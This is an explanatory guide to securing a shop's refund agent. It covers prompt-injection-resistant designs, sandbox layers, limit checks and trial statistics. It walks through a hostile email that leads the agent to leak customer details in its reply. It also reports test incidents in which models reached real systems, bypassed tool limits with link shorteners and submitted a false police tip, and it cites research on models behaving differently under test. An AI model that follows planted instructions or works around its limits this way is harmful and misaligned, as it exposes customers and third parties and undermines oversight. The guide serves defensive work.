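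The limit applies to a session, which ends when the agent starts again with an empty context. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session, so an agent might research something on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Persistent memory can undermine the separation between sessions. If an agent saves hostile text on Monday and reads it back on Tuesday, the second session has untrusted input even if no new email arrives.

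The programmer Simon Willison, whose idea of a "lethal trifecta" Meta credits as an inspiration for its rule, objected to the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without private data. He is right. Suppose a shop's agent can sort and close complaints but has no access to orders. One malicious email might get it to close every open complaint. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that it does not protect against ordinary agent mistakes. An agent that fails the rule's test needs a redesign or supervision, and passing does not replace the rest of the review.

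### Designs that resist injection

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues at ETH Zurich, IBM, Google and other institutions propose ways to build such limits into an agent's structure. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each of their six design patterns gives up some flexibility.

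| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developers did not foresee | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside data | Changing course in response to the data | Alter the contents of a call, such as the text of an email |
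| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide neatly by document | Distort the answer for the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Plans that depend on what the text says | Corrupt the text that the reading model produces |
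| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, which calls tools and models without tools | Judging whether the results answer the question | Alter the content that the program passes along |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Replies that respond to the user's own words | Influence the request that the model has already extracted |

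How much usefulness an agent loses under a pattern depends on whether outside text is supposed to determine what the agent does. If a manager asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a colleague, the assistant can plan both steps before it opens the calendar, and it loses almost no usefulness by doing so. The refund agent can't plan before it reads the stranger's email, because that email is also the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that plan-then-execute does not stop an injection in the request itself.

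The paper's closest case is a furniture retailer's chatbot that files returns and cancels orders. One option is a filter that rejects questions unrelated to furniture, but an attacker can get past it by combining a legitimate question with a malicious one. A fixed list of permitted requests is stricter and will wrongly block some honest customers. To protect other people's orders, the paper recommends making customers log in before the chatbot acts, or preventing it from reaching anyone else's data during the session. The paper argues for these trade-offs case by case and doesn't measure how many legitimate requests each design would block, so the shop would have to find that out from its own emails.

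### Singapore's approach to limits

Singapore's framework covers more kinds of failure than Meta's rule but is less definite. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance that IMDA first issued in January 2026 and updated on 20 May with industry feedback and case studies. More revisions seem likely, since CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported in October that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents.

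IMDA asks organisations to assess the likely impact of a failure and its probability. Sensitive data, irreversible actions and low tolerance for error raise the impact, while complex tasks, freedom to choose the steps and exposure to outside systems raise the probability. The organisation should then set limits before deployment by restricting the agent's tools and data, making it follow a set procedure where one exists, and preparing ways to contain it or take it offline when it malfunctions. IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review where a limit is unreliable.

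This approach would catch the invoice agent that renews a subscription without permission, since a contract is hard to reverse. The Rule of Two might miss it if every invoice came from a trusted source. But IMDA sets no score above which an organisation must redesign an agent, and leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A team under pressure to launch could complete the assessment and still accept too much risk.

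The case studies also show that the advice is hard to follow. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, built an agent to answer questions from the public. Employees check outside messages before they reach the agent, which is a strong control as long as they do it carefully. But the company's internal agents choose which information the public one receives, and the company relies partly on a defined "personality" to discourage leaks. Those measures depend on models behaving well, and IMDA advises organisations not to rely on that where a firmer limit is possible.

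### Guidelines for the refund agent

The refund agent looks worrying on most of Anthropic's questions. Its untrusted content includes every customer email and any order field that customers fill in, such as delivery notes. It can look up orders, request refunds and send replies on the shop's behalf. Its blast radius includes every customer's details as long as its credential opens the whole order database. For observability, the payment and mail systems log the agent's actions, but nobody could spot a leak quickly unless the logs also linked each reply to the orders the agent had read.

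As first described, the agent breaks the Rule of Two. It reads emails from strangers (A), can reach customer records and the payment system (B), and sends money and messages (C). The $50 cap makes C less dangerous, but the agent can still send money and messages.

One redesign keeps the agent's access but requires a person to approve every refund and reply. If each check took a minute, 1,000 requests a day would take nearly 17 hours of staff time, or slightly more than two full-time employees, and customers who wrote at night might wait until morning. The work would also be dull. At one leak in every 10,000 requests, reviewers would read 9,999 harmless drafts for each leak. If they still caught nine leaks in ten, leaks would fall from about 36 a year to about four.

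The other redesign splits the agent in two, combining the dual LLM pattern with strict formatting. One model reads the email but has no tools and no access to orders. It can only fill in a form with an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary software then checks that the order belongs to the customer. The customer must have logged in, because anyone can forge the sender's address on an email. A second model, which has access to orders and can act, decides on the refund and picks a standard reply. It sees only the form and the order record, without the delivery notes, so it never reads text written by a stranger.

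Under this design, customers get stiffer replies, must log in, and have to wait for staff if their problem does not fit the form. If one request in ten needed staff, at five minutes each, that would take a little over eight hours of staff time a day, about half as much as approving everything. A dishonest customer could still collect up to $50 by claiming that a parcel never arrived, but the same lie might work on an employee. The split design looks better for this shop because its protection against leaks does not depend on anyone's attention. A shop whose customers often have unusual problems might reasonably prefer the reviewers.

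With the split design, the guidelines fit on a page:

1. The agent has its own account, and the head of customer service is its named owner.
2. The model that reads emails has no tools and can produce only the form.
3. The order search returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and the agent's access ends when the request closes.
4. The payment system rejects refunds above $50 and second refunds on the same order. Staff handle these cases.
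5. The mail system sends the agent's replies only from approved templates, and only to the address on the customer's account.
6. The agent can use the order search, the refund request and the template reply. Any new tool or action stays off until the security team approves it.
7. The order, payment and mail systems log every attempt, including failures, under the same request number. The agent's account cannot change the logs.
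8. The manager on duty can stop the agent and cancel its credentials at any hour.

Most of these rules specify which system enforces them, so an auditor can check each one without knowing much about language models. The sandbox also needs its own rules.

### Whether strict rules drive staff to other tools

One objection to tight restrictions is that staff who find the approved agent too limited will use another one. This extends Clinton's point about slow approvals, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about controls that make legitimate work difficult. Neither offers data on the size of the effect, but it is plausible enough that a security team should plan for it.

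The objection applies to some rules much more than others. People try to avoid approval prompts, missing features and long waits, but an employee never notices that a credential expires after ten minutes or that a log is tamper-proof. A team can therefore be very strict about access while using approvals sparingly. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking, and a developer's permission to edit them lasts for the whole session. Users or their organisations can also relax the settings for low-risk projects.

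Quick reviews also help. MSD gives agents with little independence a short review and the rest a longer one. When a control blocks something, OpenAI recommends telling the people who run the agent which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception. If they know why they were refused and how to appeal, they have less reason to look for another way to do it.

The shop's customer service staff would have trouble replacing the refund agent, because the payment system would reject requests from an unregistered agent. They could more easily paste a difficult complaint into a public chatbot to get a warmer reply than the templates allow. The shop could offer them an approved drafting assistant that cannot access orders or send messages, which would satisfy the Rule of Two and take little time to review. Loosening the refund agent's order search would not help these employees and would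 expose every customer.

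## What a sandbox contains and what it leaves open

The online shop's guidelines cover what the refund agent may do at work. The shop also needs a place to test the agent first, where its mistakes can't reach customers. A sandbox provides this through enforced controls on the agent's files, networks, systems and credentials, if someone has set them up correctly.

### Sandboxes, test copies and legal schemes

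Software companies often try out changes in a staging environment, a test copy of their live systems, before customers see them. A staging environment is meant to resemble the live system, while a sandbox is meant to restrict whatever runs inside it, and an environment can do either without the other. If the shop copied its order database into staging and left staging connected to the internet, an agent there could leak every customer's address without touching a live system. An agent in a tightly restricted sandbox may still be allowed to reach live systems.

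A harness isolates nothing by itself, so it is not a sandbox. A security team told that an agent is "sandboxed" should ask where the harness runs and what else it can reach from there.

Under the EU AI Act, a "regulatory sandbox" is a legal scheme in which a public authority lets a company develop and test an AI system for a limited time, under supervision and according to an agreed plan. The scheme need not involve any technical isolation, and some of the testing can take place in real-world conditions. A company that follows the plan in good faith is protected from administrative fines but remains liable for any damage to other people. The refund agent could be tested under such a scheme with access to the whole order database.

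### The layers of a sandbox

In the lightest kind of isolation, the agent runs on a shared computer like any other program, but the operating system stops it from opening files outside one folder or starting programs that are not on a list. The agent still shares the rest of the computer, including the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices.

A container gives the agent its own set of files and hides the other programs on the machine. It looks like a separate computer from the inside, but it uses the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel, or a careless setting that shares one of the host's folders, can expose the host and every other container on it.

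A virtual machine has its own kernel and shares only the physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several virtual ones. This gives an attacker much less shared software to exploit, so a virtual machine is usually the better choice for an agent that runs code from strangers. Companies can also create a temporary virtual machine for each job and delete it afterwards, along with anything harmful the agent downloaded, though any memory the agent keeps elsewhere will survive.

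Isolating the machine does little to prevent the refund agent's most serious error, reading a stranger's order, because the order search will return that order on request. Isolation matters more for agents that run commands or open files.

Egress control limits where the agent's environment can send data. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a relay that drops anything not addressed to a destination on an approved list. Clinton calls this the strongest control against prompt injection, because an attacker who has taken over an agent still has to get the data out. The proxy has to be outside the sandbox so that the agent can't bypass it or follow an injected instruction to add the attacker's address to the list.

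Clinton adds that with such a list, there is nowhere under an attacker's control to send anything. That is true only if no outsider can receive data at the listed destinations. If the list includes a file-sharing service, an attacker with an account there could receive data through it.

Credentials need separate protection. Clinton's rule is that the environment where the agent runs should never hold a credential worth stealing. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, the agent sends its requests without any password or key. A credential broker outside the sandbox adds the credential and passes the request on, so an attacker who tricks the agent into revealing every secret it holds gets nothing useful.

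But a broker will also add the credential to a harmful request if the agent is allowed to make it. The broker also can't take back access it has already given out, as OpenAI notes, so staff still have to revoke earlier credentials or wait for them to expire.

The other layers replace the things the agent works with. A simulated tool accepts the same requests as the real one and returns a plausible answer without carrying them out. For example, a simulated payment system can confirm a $30 refund without moving any money, and a simulated mail system can save the agent's replies in a folder for staff to read. Synthetic data is made up of invented records, while masked data is made up of real records with the identifying details removed or altered. Masked data is riskier because the remaining details may still identify someone. If only one household in a village has bought a stairlift, the order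 identifies that household even without a name.

| Layer | Cost in realism | Cost in effort |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Low, though some programs fail when they can't open files they expect | Working out which files and programs the task needs |
| Container | Low | Low for a company that already runs its software in containers |
| Virtual machine | Low for most office tasks | More memory, slower starts and another operating system to keep updated |
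| Egress proxy | The agent can't use websites that nobody thought to list | Updating the list as services change |
| Credential broker | Almost none, since the agent gets the same answers | Connecting every system through the broker |
| Simulated tools | High, because they rarely reproduce the real system's errors and delays | Building one for each tool and changing it whenever the real tool changes |
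| Synthetic or masked data | High for synthetic data, which lacks the odd cases nobody imagined, and lower for masked data | Writing believable records, or checking that masking removed enough |

When the agent goes live, the shop can keep the virtual machine, the proxy and the broker, which take away little that the agent needs, but it can't keep the simulated mail system or the invented orders, which protect best against a leak. These imitations also make the trial less like real work, and even good ones may give misleading results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable live use.

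### A hostile email in the sandbox

Suppose the shop tests its original design for the refund agent, in which one model reads emails and writes the replies. (In the split design, hostile text never reaches a model that can look up orders, so most of this attack would fail at the start.) The agent runs in a temporary virtual machine. Its proxy allows connections to the model provider and to the shop's order, payment and mail systems, and a broker adds the credentials. By late in the trial, the shop has connected the agent to live orders and email. The order search still covers the whole database.

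An email arrives about a broken kettle. Below the complaint is a note that looks like a message from the shop's management, with instructions to send the names and addresses of the last 50 customers to an outside address. In the worst case, the model tries to follow all of the instructions.

The agent first requests the 50 orders. The virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because the order search is one of the agent's permitted tools. If the note had contained a request for files from the host computer, the virtual machine would have helped, because the agent can't see those files.

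The broker then adds the database credential because the request comes from the right agent and goes to an approved system. The attacker never sees the credential, so he can't search the database himself later. But the agent now has 50 customers' details in its context, the text the model is working from.

Next, the agent tries to upload the details to the outside address, and the proxy drops the connection and records the attempt. The agent tries email instead. The proxy allows this because it can detect only a connection to the shop's own mail system, not the message's recipient. The mail system sends the details out if it lets the agent write to anyone, but rejects the message if it lets the agent reply only to the person who wrote in.

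However, the person who wrote in is the attacker. The agent has to answer him about the kettle, and it can put the 50 names and addresses in that reply. At about 100 characters each, they come to 5,000 characters, which fits in any email. Every layer has worked as the shop configured it, but the data has left in an email reply, which the agent must be able to send to do its job.

Because of leaks like this one, OpenAI recommends testing combinations of tools as seriously as individual tools. The shop's order search and mail system could each pass a separate test, and the shop could still have this leak.

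Some fixes only make the leak smaller. With a limit of 500 characters per reply, the attacker would get about five customers' details from each email, and could send ten emails to get about 50. A filter that holds back any reply containing another customer's name would catch a plain copy of the records, but might miss one that the model had reworded or abbreviated. A reviewer who read every reply would probably notice 50 addresses, but might miss a single address.

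The narrow order search in the shop's guidelines addresses the problem at its source, and the approved reply templates remove the free text that could carry the records. Both belong in the agent's design, whatever kind of machine it runs on. Even spending the shop's whole budget on stronger virtual machines would add almost no protection against this email.

If the same email had arrived earlier in the trial, when the shop was using simulated mail and invented orders, it would have harmed nobody. The reply, listing 50 invented customers, would have gone into a folder. Staff who read it would have learned that they had to narrow the order search before connecting the agent to real customers.

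### Temporary virtual machines at Anthropic

Coding agents are better suited to a sandbox than the refund agent is, because their work can wait for someone to check it. Clinton reports that, as of July 2026, an internal agent wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. He says the company can do this safely mainly because the agent works in temporary virtual machines separate from the company's production keys and accounts, and because a person reviews each change before it becomes part of the company's software.

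Review keeps a proposed code change from affecting the live product until someone accepts it, and the reviewer can see the whole change. The refund agent's replies aren't reviewed, so each one takes effect as soon as the customer opens it. The shop could hold these replies for review too, but it would need about two full-time employees to read them.

The figure shows that a large company can use this arrangement for a lot of real work. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement is safe, since Clinton doesn't report how many faulty changes the reviewers caught or missed. As agents submit more code, the reviewers' attention becomes more important and probably harder to maintain.

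A product may also run only partly in a sandbox. Remote sessions of Claude Cowork run in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's computers, but tasks that need an employee's own files, browser or screen go through a desktop app that reaches the employee's computer directly. A security team that approved Cowork based on its remote sandbox would not have assessed that direct access.

### Test agents on real websites

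When isolation is missing or incomplete, a model under test can reach real computer systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to such systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities, which makes them a poor guide to how an office agent would behave, but the configuration mistake is much more ordinary.

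In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had not given the models clear enough boundaries in their prompts, and it had no reliable process for checking that a sandbox was sealed and no monitor that could step in during a test.

The prompts may have made matters worse by telling the models that they had no internet access. This was false, and Anthropic thinks it may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the isolation fails, whereas the description becomes false and may mislead the model. Similarly, the shop should avoid telling its refund agent that all the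 customers are invented, in case a real one gets through.

On 9 October, Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on behaviour it considers much less severe. The report groups the cases into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It left out names and some details to protect the sites, so outsiders can't judge most of the cases for themselves.

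Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this from Anthropic in October and found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

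Anthropic can take little credit for that outcome, because the website's spam handling stopped the tip, rather than anything in the test. The agent had a live connection and a task that encouraged it to use whatever page it landed on. With saved copies of the pages, it could have filled in the same form without sending anything to anyone, but the test would have been less realistic because saved pages can't respond as live ones do.

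Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. The link-shortening cases show why it matters where a limit is placed. Claude got around limits in one tool, but a proxy that handled all outgoing traffic and allowed only listed addresses would have blocked the shortening service too, unless someone had listed it.

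The company said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Training may reduce the number of attempts, but cutting the connection protects outside websites immediately, even from a model that still makes them. However, Anthropic can no longer use those evaluations to see how its models handle the live web.

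An ordinary company is less likely to test agents on random websites, but it could easily make a similar mistake. If the shop's trial used invented customers whose email addresses happened to exist, a live mail system would send refund notices to strangers. The shop can avoid this by using a simulated mail system or addresses on a domain it owns.

### Checking that the limits hold

A limit has no visible effect until an agent runs into it. If the proxy failed to load its list and let everything through, the refund agent would go on answering complaints as before, so a month of good results would not show that the proxy was working.

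In September 2026, GitHub released a tool that checks the settings companies use to control its coding assistant, Copilot. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by Convective, a consultancy that sets up AI systems, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed or unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". Even a correctly written settings file may not be the one in force, so Convective recommends starting a new agent session after every change and checking which rules it loaded.

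A more convincing check is to try to break the rules on purpose. The shop could write a script that runs in the agent's environment and tries to open a forbidden folder, reach a blocked website and use a credential the agent should not have. Each attempt should fail with an error. The script should also make a request that the rules allow, because otherwise a broken network connection could be mistaken for working restrictions.

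Convective would run such a script after every change, since updating a tool can disable a rule that worked at setup. Anthropic asks its outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. At 1,000 requests a day, a broken rule could go unnoticed for 7,000 requests with a weekly check and 1,000 with a daily one. The script should take only a few seconds, so the shop has little reason to check only weekly.

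The shop should look for the results in the proxy and mail system records. An agent's statement that something blocked it is weak evidence, because the model may be wrong about why a request failed. OpenAI recommends showing that a control works at the boundary it protects and recording both the attempt and the outcome. For the hostile email, the shop would send the agent a harmless imitation and check whether the outgoing reply contains other customers' details.

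A script can test only the routes that its author thought of. The shop could also add decoys, such as invented customers in the order database, and have the mail system hold any reply that contains one of their names. No legitimate request would involve these customers, so a match would be a strong sign of a leak. But with one decoy in every 100 records, a leak of 50 random records would include a decoy only about 40% of the time, and a leak of a single record would almost always go undetected. Decoys can therefore help catch large thefts, but they are poor at catching the misdirected reply that worries the shop most.

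Convective warns that some tools run the agent without a sandbox when they can't apply a limit. The sandbox that GitHub added to its Copilot app in September 2026 stops with an error instead, which is annoying for the developer but much safer. It doesn't cover cloud sessions or remote computers, so a company needs a list of every place where an agent can run and which limits apply there. The list should also include settings that nobody has chosen. Since 22 October 2026, any Copilot feature that a company hasn't configured has followed the company's general default, which may be more permissive than the security team would have chosen.

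Monitoring can catch some of the failures that these checks miss. After the July incidents, Anthropic added a classifier, a model that sorts activity into categories, to detect agents that aggressively probe a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It will miss some attempts, so it works best as a backup to limits that don't depend on a model's judgement.

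A capable model may also escape a correctly sealed sandbox, as OpenAI disclosed in 2026, but most organisations have more reason to worry about faulty settings. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task is possible, because an agent that can't complete its task will often look for another way. The shop should make sure that the simulated order search returns orders before the trial begins. If the search is broken, the agent may look for the orders elsewhere, including outside the sandbox.

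## What a sandbox trial can prove

Once the online shop has checked the limits and the simulated order search works, it can begin its trial. Suppose it gives the refund agent 1,000 old complaints, using the original design in which one model reads each email and writes the reply. The agent resolves 960 of them correctly and never sends one customer's details to another. That 96% success rate is a fair estimate of how often the agent does its job. The absence of leaks is harder to interpret, because an agent that leaked once a day on average at full volume would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 requests without a leak.

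### What to measure

Task success is the share of requests that the agent resolves as a competent employee would. Old complaints suit this measure because staff have already decided them. Staff will have got some wrong, though, and if the shop doesn't check those decisions, it may mark the agent's correct answers as failures. Published tests also contain errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

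Leaks and other serious errors need a separate count. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

The shop should also count the agent's attempts to exceed its limits, including those that a control blocks or that do no harm. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent skips an identity check because the caller has given a booking reference. The caller is genuine, so no harm results, but an impostor who guessed a reference could get through too. The refund agent would have a similar near miss if it looked up a stranger's order but left it out of the reply. Near misses are probably much more common than leaks, so even a short trial may produce enough of them to study.

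Testing against hostile input requires a separate set of emails, because few ordinary complaints contain an attack. Sacra's *Preproduction Control for AI Agents* quotes an unnamed security chief at a Fortune 500 company who described using one test environment for both penetration testing and prompt injection testing, to verify that an agent would be safe in production. These tests are useful for showing that particular attacks fail, but they can't verify that an agent is safe, because the next attacker may try something else.

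### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent that handles a complaint correctly once may get the same complaint wrong the next time. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts succeed is

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, since 0.9^5 is about 0.59. For a set of different tasks, testers raise each task's success rate to the power of the number of attempts, then average the results.

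This average can distinguish between agents with the same task success rate. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every complaint, while another always succeeds on nine complaints in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both have a success rate of 90%, but over five attempts the first scores 59% and the second 90%. The second agent is easier to manage, because the shop can find out which complaints it fails on and send those to staff.

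Some developers report pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for a coding agent if a programmer can test five versions and keep the one that works. The refund agent gets one attempt at each email, so pass@k would make it look much better than it is.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files. All the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had low consistency, often failing tasks they could solve on another attempt. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words, so agents with ordinary settings may vary more.

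Most models coped well when the researchers simulated outages or rearranged the data. Many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, although the latest models handled this somewhat better. Customers make requests to the refund agent in their own words, so the shop should test each complaint in several wordings.

The newest models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind of violation for every model. A language model judged which actions broke the rules, and its mistakes add errors to the results. The 26 tasks, run five times each, come to only 130 runs, which can reveal common mistakes but give very little information about a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests.

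### The rule of three

A trial without a single leak still sets an upper limit on how often the agent leaks. Suppose the agent leaks on a fraction p of requests, independently each time. The chance that one request is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n requests in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. A high leak rate would make a clean trial very unlikely. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

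(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to ten a day |
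| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to three a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to one a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to one every ten days |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but a clean trial can't show that it is. The bound can also be too low. If a company runs a 1,000-run trial on each of 20 agents whose true rate is exactly 0.3%, it should expect one to pass by luck.

If the shop wants to rule out more than one leak in 10,000 requests, or about 36 a year, it needs 30,000 runs without a leak. To have a 90% chance of achieving that, an agent would have to be much better, leaking no more than about once in 285,000 requests.

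A single leak in the trial raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is nearly five leaks a day after a trial of 1,000 runs. If the shop then fixes the agent, it has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested the old version.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every leak. If reviewers catch only half of them, the leak rate could be as high as 0.6% after 1,000 apparently clean runs, rather than 0.3%. The shop can avoid most of this problem by having software check each reply against the order records and flag any that contain another customer's details.

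A long trial is a poor substitute for an enforced control. Even 30,000 clean runs would not rule out 36 leaks a year. But the shop can test a narrow order search fairly quickly, and the search works the same way for an email that nobody thought to include in the trial.

### When live requests differ from test requests

The rule of three applies to independent runs on the kind of requests the agent will meet at work. A shop that runs 50 emails 20 times each learns a lot about how the agent handles those 50, but its 1,000 tests don't meet that condition. If some emails cause a leak every time and others never do, the repeats add nothing, and the bound on the share of dangerous emails is 3/50, or 6%. Testing 1,000 different emails is much better for estimating leaks.

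Even 1,000 different emails can miss a rare kind of request. Suppose one complaint in 2,000 comes from a customer who has received a stranger's parcel, and the agent always replies with the stranger's address. A random sample of 1,000 complaints has about a 61% chance of containing no such email. At full volume, the agent would leak an address about every other day. The rule of three allows for this, since one in 2,000 is well below 0.3%, but a manager who sees a clean trial may overlook the risk.

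The shop can do better by writing 100 emails about misdelivered parcels. It can then estimate the leaks such emails would cause by multiplying the agent's failure rate on the test emails by how often real ones arrive. This only works for problems that somebody has thought of, so the shop needs the random sample as well.

Requests also change over time. OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain part of the variation. Still, a trial on complaints from March may be a poor guide to December, when the shop has more new customers and more presents arriving late.

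The assumption of random sampling fails for attackers, because they choose which emails to send. Suppose the refund agent resists 1,000 hostile emails in the trial. It's still possible that 0.3% of such attacks would succeed, which is enough for an attacker who keeps trying. Real attackers may do better, since they can read the agent's replies and build on the wording that came closest. The shop should therefore treat a run of failed attacks as fairly weak evidence of safety, even though a successful one is strong evidence of a problem.

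### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of records from each kind of standard test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, for example when a request read like an exam question or asked for a file called "solution.py".

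Recognising a test when asked is weaker evidence than acting on it. The researchers also looked for unprompted mentions in the model's reasoning that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so these figures could be too low.

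Models don't always behave better when they notice a test. The ones Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in tests than in live use. Whether a model does better or worse, the trial gives a wrong measure of its behavior in live use, and the shop can't correct for the error without knowing how large the effect is.

Making the trial more like ordinary work helps keep the agent from recognizing it as a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the next reply in real conversations, all three of their measures of test awareness came within a factor of 2.6 of those for live use. The shop could use real complaints with the names and addresses replaced, and avoid customers called "Test User 7" or 1,000 orders with the same date.

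Simulated tools can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In a separate experiment with coding agents, the researchers had one language model imitate the responses of real tools and another try to tell the imitations from the originals. At first, the imitations passed as real in only 11.6% of comparisons. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some live services. The shop could similarly base its simulated order search on recorded responses from the real one, including errors and delays.

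### Forecasting failures too rare to test

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a July 2026 paper, warns that unlikely events can become certain to happen eventually when a model is used at large scale. At 1,000 requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about once every three years. A model provider that handles a billion requests a day would see it 1,000 times daily. Providers therefore have the most reason to forecast failures that no test has produced.

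Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast rare failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Their method relies on the fact that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that looks harmless after one attempt may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and use it to measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure.

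The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, for each of perhaps 1,000 test prompts. Testers can run each prompt many times, or read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
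4. Extend the line to a much rarer prompt, such as the worst in 100,000, and convert its score back into a probability.

On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most leak-prone email in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, and the most leak-prone in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. After two more tenfold increases it falls to 3.9, so the worst email in 100,000 should have about a 2% chance of causing a leak. The refund agent would receive an email that bad roughly every 100 days.

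Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on prompts asking for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. The method also worked fairly well for predicting when a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

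These are good results for a forecast, but a tenfold error is large in practice. For the shop, it is the difference between one leak every ten days and one every day. The forecasts depend on only ten scores and assume that live prompts resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt, and their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test.

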